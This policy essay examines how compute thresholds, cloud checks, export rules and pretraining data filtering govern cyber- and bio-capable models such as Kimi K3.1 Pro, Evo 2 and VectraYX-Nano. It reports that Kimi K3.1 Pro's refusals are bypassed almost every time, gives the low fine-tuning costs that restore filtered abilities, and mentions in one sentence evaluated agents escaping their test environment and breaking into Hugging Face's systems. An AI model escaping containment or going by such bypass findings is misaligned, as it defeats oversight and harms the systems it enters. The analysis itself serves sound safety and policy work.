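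When methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so the rule misses models that it would once have covered. Matching GPT-2's benchmark score in January 2026 took some 40 to 75 times fewer operations than OpenAI's training run in 2019. OpenAI's chips could have performed at most 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in the time they had, and at 22–40% of their peak they performed about 1.8 to 3.3 × 10^21. Karpathy's 2026 run used 4.3 × 10^19. If a government in 2019 had set a threshold of 10^21 to cover models like GPT-2, Karpathy's run would fall below it by a factor of 23.

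That is a 1.7- to 1.85-fold reduction each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated a faster rate in 2024, with the compute needed for a given level of language modelling halving about every eight months. After the three years since EU negotiators settled on 10^25, a developer could match a 10^25-FLOP model of 2023 with 1.6 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the first rate, or about 4.4 × 10^23 at the second. Renting that much compute would cost between about $700,000 and $3 million, compared with $16 million for 10^25 FLOP.

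Some capable models have already been trained with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of that amount, and R1, which DeepSeek built on it, came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, its open-weight model of February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That implies 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, although later training may have added a good deal. On cyber tasks, GLM-5 was less than six months behind the best closed models. An open model that capable matters far more for controlling access to hacking ability than a closed model that easily exceeds the threshold, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

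Both the EU and California expected their compute thresholds to become outdated. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. They would have to raise it as the frontier advances to keep covering only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability as that ability gets cheaper. California has chosen to cover the most advanced models, since its department must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind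 the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law.

### A filter for the most capable models

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known case for thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the most suitable measure for a first filter. It correlates with a model's ability and therefore with its risk. Unlike a test score, it can be calculated before training starts, and an outsider can check it against chips and cloud bills. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply.

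They describe compute as an imperfect proxy, not a measure of danger, and say regulators should update it and combine it with other measures. They say crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, such as tests of what the model can do, and the test results should determine what safeguards it needs.

By this standard, the rules work correctly when they exclude VectraYX-Nano, because a model that scores barely above chance at choosing a tool does not need to be examined.

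PrivEsc-LLM is a harder case because it does one attack task very well. But a compute threshold was never likely to cover it, because its total training compute is below 10^24 FLOP, even including all of Alibaba's training.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, sees such gaps as a reason to distrust compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, fine-tuning, external tools and extra compute when the model answers can make it more capable without adding much to its training compute. She finds no clear justification for the numbers governments chose, and concludes that thresholds as currently designed will probably fail to reduce risk. If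 governments use them anyway, she recommends setting them relative to other models released around the same time and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

The cases in the earlier sections support Hooker's argument for narrow tasks. Booz Allen and AISLE both got strong results from weaker models by adding supporting software. Adding that software takes no training compute, so no rule based on training compute could account for the improvement.

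On broad, difficult tasks, the evidence supports Heim and Koessler. No small model has finished a whole cyber range, and only OpenAI's newest models have beaten Zero Energy. A filter that directs regulators to these models first is useful even if it misses many less capable ones.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how lawmakers will use the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler want it to trigger testing, while Hooker fears that a model below it will look officially safe. The EU's law guards against this by letting the Commission designate smaller models, but that only helps if the Commission tests models below the threshold. California's law has no equivalent power, so it doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever that model can do.

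### What else a law could count

Lawmakers could require direct tests for dangerous abilities. Formally, the AI Act's criterion for systemic risk is already "high-impact capabilities", and the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model has them. Tests can be cheap to run, as the Zero Energy attempts were, though AISI and its partners first had to build the network.

A capability test comes after training, so a developer can't know in advance whether a law that relies on one will apply. The result also depends heavily on how the testers set up the model, as Booz Allen's results show. When California's officials review the law's definitions, they must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does much better than test scores on all three, so capability tests are more likely to supplement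 the compute threshold than to replace it.

A different approach is to put duties on companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and suggested a company's spending on AI research and development as one trigger. A spending trigger is harder to avoid than a limit on a single run's operations because it also counts failed experiments and the cost of buying a teacher model's answers. It would also exclude students and lone engineers by design.

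California and New York partly take this approach by placing stricter duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but revenue is a weaker choice. A company that gives its models away may earn little from them and so escape those duties. No rule for large companies would have covered the two students who published a copy of GPT-2 in 2019.

Lower thresholds for sensitive data, like the one in the 2023 order, are less effective than they seem. The order's limit of 10^23 FLOP would have covered some biological models, such as ESM3, a 2024 protein model whose largest version took about 10^24 FLOP. It would have missed AlphaFold, which Pilz and colleagues estimate took 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit. It also applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a general model with some biological fine-tuning would have come under the ordinary limit of 10^26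 FLOP.

For cybersecurity, a special threshold makes even less sense. Security manuals overlap with ordinary programming documentation, and every good coding model learns from both. To cover VectraYX-Nano, the threshold would have to be around 10^17 FLOP, which an efficiently used H100 performs in about four minutes for 16 cents.

### Making cloud companies check their customers

Rules for developers depend on developers reporting their own training runs. Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long, so governments have also turned to them for this information.

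In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks drew on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting requirement drew on Biden's 2023 order. The proposal didn't define "large". It left the technical details for the Commerce Secretary to publish later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

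The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the range of services covered had no coherent limits and that the proposal gave too little guidance on what counts as an adequate check. It also argued that many providers don't have the customer information the department wanted. This is plausible for companies that sell through resellers, because the reseller deals with the customer. The group asked the department to promote industry programmes against abuse before imposing requirements.

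Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and the proposal has gone no further. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* still lists it as under consideration after consultation, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) marks it as not enacted. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reporting requirement. A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026 and would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

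An export rule did take effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, a position it adopted in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

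"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For each chip, this measure multiplies the peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, that gives

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. The rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once, whereas the AI Act counts operations over a whole training run. At 40% of their peak, 760 H100s would pass 10^23 FLOP in under four days and 10^25 in a little over a year. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could do enough computation in a year to train DeepSeek-V3 almost three times. It might also be able to rent chips in several unconnected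 data centres. The rule is weeks old, and the department is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so these details may change.

### Why a four-hour job stays out of sight

Santillana trained VectraYX-Nano on one L4 chip, which counts for about 1,900 units under the export rule, so reaching the limit would take roughly 6,200 of them. If he had used an American cloud company, the 2024 proposal would have required it to check his identity because he is a foreign customer, but not to report his training run under any plausible definition of a large model.

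Even if the company had known who he was, it would not have known what he was doing. It sees an account, a bill for about $4 and a chip that stays busy for four hours. Processing video or fitting a model of house prices can look the same. To learn more, the company would have to inspect the customer's files, and businesses use cloud services on the understanding that providers won't do that.

Small runs also don't need a cloud company. Normann and colleagues used a research cluster, and Munene trained one of his models on a Mac. The volunteers behind NanoColibri took turns renting a single GPU, so even a perfect customer check would have found a few people each renting one GPU for a while.

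Developers can't hide large runs this way, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. That usually means keeping them together on a fast network, which few companies can supply. Cloud checks are therefore most reliable for the runs that compute thresholds already cover, where they can confirm what developers report. They reveal almost nothing about small runs, which don't require rented servers.

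### What a lower limit would cost students

Training PrivEsc-LLM took 53 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 48 in a weekend's rental of one H100. If a government set a compute threshold low enough to cover such runs, it would also cover a large share of ordinary research and hobby projects, and regulators would have to find the few worrying ones among them.

An hour of paperwork costs about $160 at the researcher's salary used earlier. That is more than the cost of the PrivEsc-LLM training run and 40 times the cost of Santillana's original run. A company can absorb this, but a student who wants to train a dozen versions of a small model may drop the experiment.

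Identity checks would most burden people outside the countries where the large cloud companies are based. The 2024 proposal singled out foreign customers, a group that includes nearly everyone for whom a $4 training run is a rare opportunity. A student at a poorly equipped college in Bangladesh has fewer alternatives to an American cloud service than a student at an American research university. New York's exemption for its own colleges shows how easily a rule can protect researchers close to the lawmakers and leave out others.

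Identity records give investigators a place to start after an attack. But most customers already pay by card, which can identify them, so requiring these records would help mainly at services that accept anonymous payment. Rules aimed at those services would burden far fewer people than a duty to report small training runs.

Such a duty would improve security very little. It would not have stopped anyone from getting PrivEsc-LLM, whose weights are free to download.

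## Open release with a capability held back: data filtering in security and biology

Rules on training compute and cloud rental don't affect weights that are already public. By then, protection depends on what the developer taught the model. A developer can try to release a model that is good at most things but lacks one dangerous ability, usually by removing the relevant material from its training data. But anyone can train a published model further, so the strength of this safeguard depends on how much it costs to teach the model the missing subject.

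### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with the successor to Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the British and American institutes had tested in July. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's finding that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, though nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

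For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed security data from both and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot may also have considered the law, since a week earlier China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

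The company measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to produce a working attack. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
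| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and even that may overstate its effect. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks. If so, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, and a rerun could easily give a different gap. The remaining improvement over Kimi K3 would be ten tasks, which is much less likely to be luck.

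At face value, the removal met Moonshot's standard. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored just below DeepSeek's open model on this test and would have beaten it without the removal. But the standard is loose. Maier reports Moonshot's statement that the model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and AISI had already found that open models usually lag closed ones by four to seven months.

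The 81% doesn't mean that the model can exploit four in five real flaws. Moonshot's test must be considerably easier than ExploitBench, because Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never managed to run code of its choice in the July tests on ExploitBench. NIST, the American standards agency, reports an overall ExploitBench score of 32% for Kimi K3, which apparently reflects credit for earlier steps.

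TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that the weights had been released. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits each it needs at least 18 H100s just to hold the weights. Renting those costs $52 an hour at Runpod's lowest December price, which a company can afford but few hobbyists would pay for long.

Neither government institute appears to have published a test of the new model by early December. The independent evidence so far covers the model's refusals, not the data removal. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that users can get round its refusals almost every time. The refusals therefore offer little protection against a determined user,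 who is held back mainly by what the model can't do.

### Removing a subject before pretraining

Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3 after pretraining had finished, so it could not remove any security text already in Kimi K3's pretraining data. Developers can also filter data before pretraining, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, identical except that some had text related to biological threats filtered out of their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training one model takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $36,000 of H100 time at $2.29 an hour and 40% of peak speed.

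The filter starts with a list of keywords, which a larger language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. A program then flags every training document that contains at least two of them. This caught 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues deleted them all. For the final stage, which uses more carefully chosen text, they tried two versions of the filter. The strict version again deleted every document with at least two keywords. The milder one passed those documents to a classifier, a small model trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, which cleared nearly half of them.

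They put the classifier's share of the training compute at 0.83%. That counts arithmetic, and the bill for chips looks different. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half:

80 × 36 = 2,880 GPU-hours

2,880 × $2.29 ≈ $6,600

This is between 10% and 18% of the chip time needed to pretrain one of these models at the speeds used earlier. But the chip time for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, and a developer can reuse the filtered text. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, filtering would take negligible chip time compared with pretraining.

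O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects when they tested general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They warn that deleting so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also modest, because they stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

WMDP-Bio asks about biology that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

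### How long the ignorance lasts

Developers more often add safeguards after pretraining, by training the model to refuse certain requests or to scramble its own processing of them. Further training usually undoes these safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. This is probably because later safeguards suppress knowledge that is still in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

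The effect of filtering also lasted through ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge, while the best of the safeguards added later quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered model to answer customers' questions therefore won't accidentally restore that knowledge.

The safeguard fails when the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. The researchers reply that a person with the same search engine could read them too, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where a capable agent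 might save an expert months of reading. Tests on models this small can't measure how much such an agent would help.

Teaching the models falsehoods did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the documents used to build their keyword list so that they contained errors, and mixed these versions into the final stage of training. The models often scored higher than those with filtering alone, perhaps because even wrong biology taught them to recognise what a right answer looks like.

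Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on an H200, a newer chip than the H100, and costs around $50. That is less than half the price of training PrivEsc-LLM. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

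They expect the data to be the harder part. WMDP reported a cost of over $200,000 for its datasets and test questions, which cover only a harmless stand-in for the real subject. Assembling dangerous material would take experts and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, but this is only a reasonable guess, because nobody has established how good the material must be. Someone who already has the material would pay about $50 for training.

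Newer methods may raise that cost. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also trained the model throughout pretraining to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. In a test on a one-billion-parameter model, with medical papers standing in for the unwanted text, an outsider would need more than 20 times as much text to bring the model level with an unfiltered one. If that factor held for the *Deep Ignorance* models, $50 would become about $1,000. Anyone serious could still afford that, but might not be able to find 20 times as much specialist text.

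Filtering seems to affect larger models more, as Rathi and Radford found with general language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), they note that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, and that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. A filter that classifies whole documents can miss a sentence of unwanted information in an otherwise harmless document, which is a reason to remove individual tokens instead.

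### Evo 2 and models of viral proteins

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text, which makes the unwanted material easier to identify. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts DNA. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) reports that the developers trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and that it can process a million at once. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans and other animals, plants and fungi.

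The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and took an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about 20 times the threshold for models trained on biological data in the 2023 US executive order, which was no longer in force when Evo 2 came out. Retraining the model with the excluded viruses would cost around $3.5 million in rented chips, so the only cheap way to add the missing capability is to adapt the published weights. Later work found that further training could restore some of that capability, but how much was lost is unknown because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

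Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, made that comparison for protein models. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other predictions almost unchanged, and the difference grew with model size. The protection was uneven, since one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss and filtering made almost no difference for some others.

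Further training on the removed material closed the gap. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours, which cost $47 to $79 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. By the rule of thumb, that is less than half a percent of the pretraining compute. They call filtering moderately effective but not durable against someone with a modest budget and the relevant data. The data for these models is easy to get because protein sequences are in public databases.

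### Why security data is harder to withhold

VectraYX-Nano's security material came largely from public vulnerability records and manuals. Those records are public because administrators can't fix flaws they don't know about. If a government restricted the records to keep them out of training data, defenders would immediately be worse off, and attackers would still have the copies they had already made.

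Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, so a filter can't cleanly separate the two. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Exploiting a flaw takes some precise knowledge, but much of the work is reading code closely and trying things until one works. Moonshot kept its coding tasks, and its model still solved 81% of the exploits. To remove that remaining ability, Moonshot would probably have had to release a model that was worse at programming.

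Security researchers can also make new training data on a computer. Normann and colleagues generated practice machines, Lbath and colleagues planted flaws in real software, and in both projects a program checked whether the model had succeeded. Biology has no such program for most important questions, so someone has to run an experiment, which takes a laboratory, trained staff and weeks of work. The most informative data, such as measurements of how changes in a virus's genes affect its behaviour, therefore comes from a limited number of laboratories, which could decide who receives it.

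The laboratory is a barrier for the model's users as well. A person with a dangerous biological design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas an intruder who downloads a hacking model needs only a computer. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA also screen their orders. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks like those used in work with viruses. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and current models are far stronger, so the result is reassuring mainly about the models of 2025. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills.

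### Tiers for biological data

If the data is the bottleneck, controlling access to it might protect open models better than any change to their training. The best-known proposal, published in *Science* in early 2026, would sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Most data would stay open, with tighter controls on the small part most likely to teach a model how viruses spread or cause disease. Researchers who wanted the most sensitive data would have to pass checks and work with it on secure computers.

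Milder versions of this already exist. WMDP's collection of biology papers is available only to people who register, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

Developers can also offer different levels of access to the finished model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model could filter its training data and let approved biologists connect the model to a separate library of sensitive material. The model's ability to use information from the prompt, which makes filtering weak in an open model, would be useful in this arrangement.

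Advocates of open science object that vaccine developers and public health agencies need much the same data as a would-be attacker, and need it quickly in an outbreak. They have fought limits on sharing data before. GISAID, the main database for influenza and coronavirus genomes, makes its users register and forbids them to pass the data on. In January 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to share coronavirus genomes without such limits. GISAID's defenders answered that many laboratories would not have shared their data without its rules, especially in poorer countries, where scientists feared that richer groups would publish their findings first.

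Laboratories shared millions of genomes through GISAID even though it requires users to register, which suggests that not every restriction stops research. But registering takes minutes, while a security check can take months. A small university abroad might never pass one, even if it had collected the samples itself.

A harder problem for the tiers is that viral sequences are already in public databases and on thousands of private disks. Nobody can recall them, and the protein models show that using them costs little. Tiers could therefore protect only data that scientists have yet to produce. They would be most useful if future dangerous models need better measurements than anyone has published, which is plausible but unproven.

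### Testing the worst version before release

Because outsiders can retrain an open model, testing the published version understates the risk. The developer can instead train the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and measure the result. OpenAI did this before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, fine-tuning the larger one to perform as well as it could on biology and cybersecurity tasks.

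Even then, the model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have slightly extended what open models of the time could do in biology, but it wasn't a substantial advance over them in either field. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

Few developers have the staff and computing power for a test like this, and OpenAI had good reason to be thorough about a model it could never withdraw. But it also wanted to release the model, so a test by an outside team would have been more persuasive. Such a test can only set a lower bound on the danger, because someone else may find a better attack, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, because better training methods and data appear after the weights are released.

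Moonshot's 81% is for the model as released. A hostile fine-tuning test would show whether a few hundred dollars of further training closes the 9.5-point gap. If it does, 90.5% or higher is the more accurate figure for the published weights.

Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 and at first offered the model only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai planned to publish the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. Two weeks is long enough to find a serious unexpected problem, but it gives defenders very little time to fix anything compared with the months that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview.

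### The case for and against publishing

Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models let outsiders study how a model works and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Anyone can examine their filtered and unfiltered models side by side, for example, which no closed developer allows.

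The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". After a competitor launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But keeping the weights private doesn't remove the danger either. A few weeks before Brockman's warning, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

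Much of the disagreement is about what a release should be compared with. Moonshot, OpenAI and Lbath and colleagues all asked how much their model would add to what people could already get. This comparison is fair for a single release but works poorly for a series of them. On Moonshot's test, the score of its open models rose from 33.3% to 81.0% in about three months. The second release could still be considered a small addition because DeepSeek's open model had scored slightly higher. If every developer reasons this way, open models can become very dangerous without any single release adding much.

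Comparing a model with those already released is easier to defend in security, because software makers can fix flaws while capabilities spread, provided that users install the updates. Biology has no equivalent, since a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. A developer whose model could help someone design a virus therefore has much less reason to be reassured that a rival published first.
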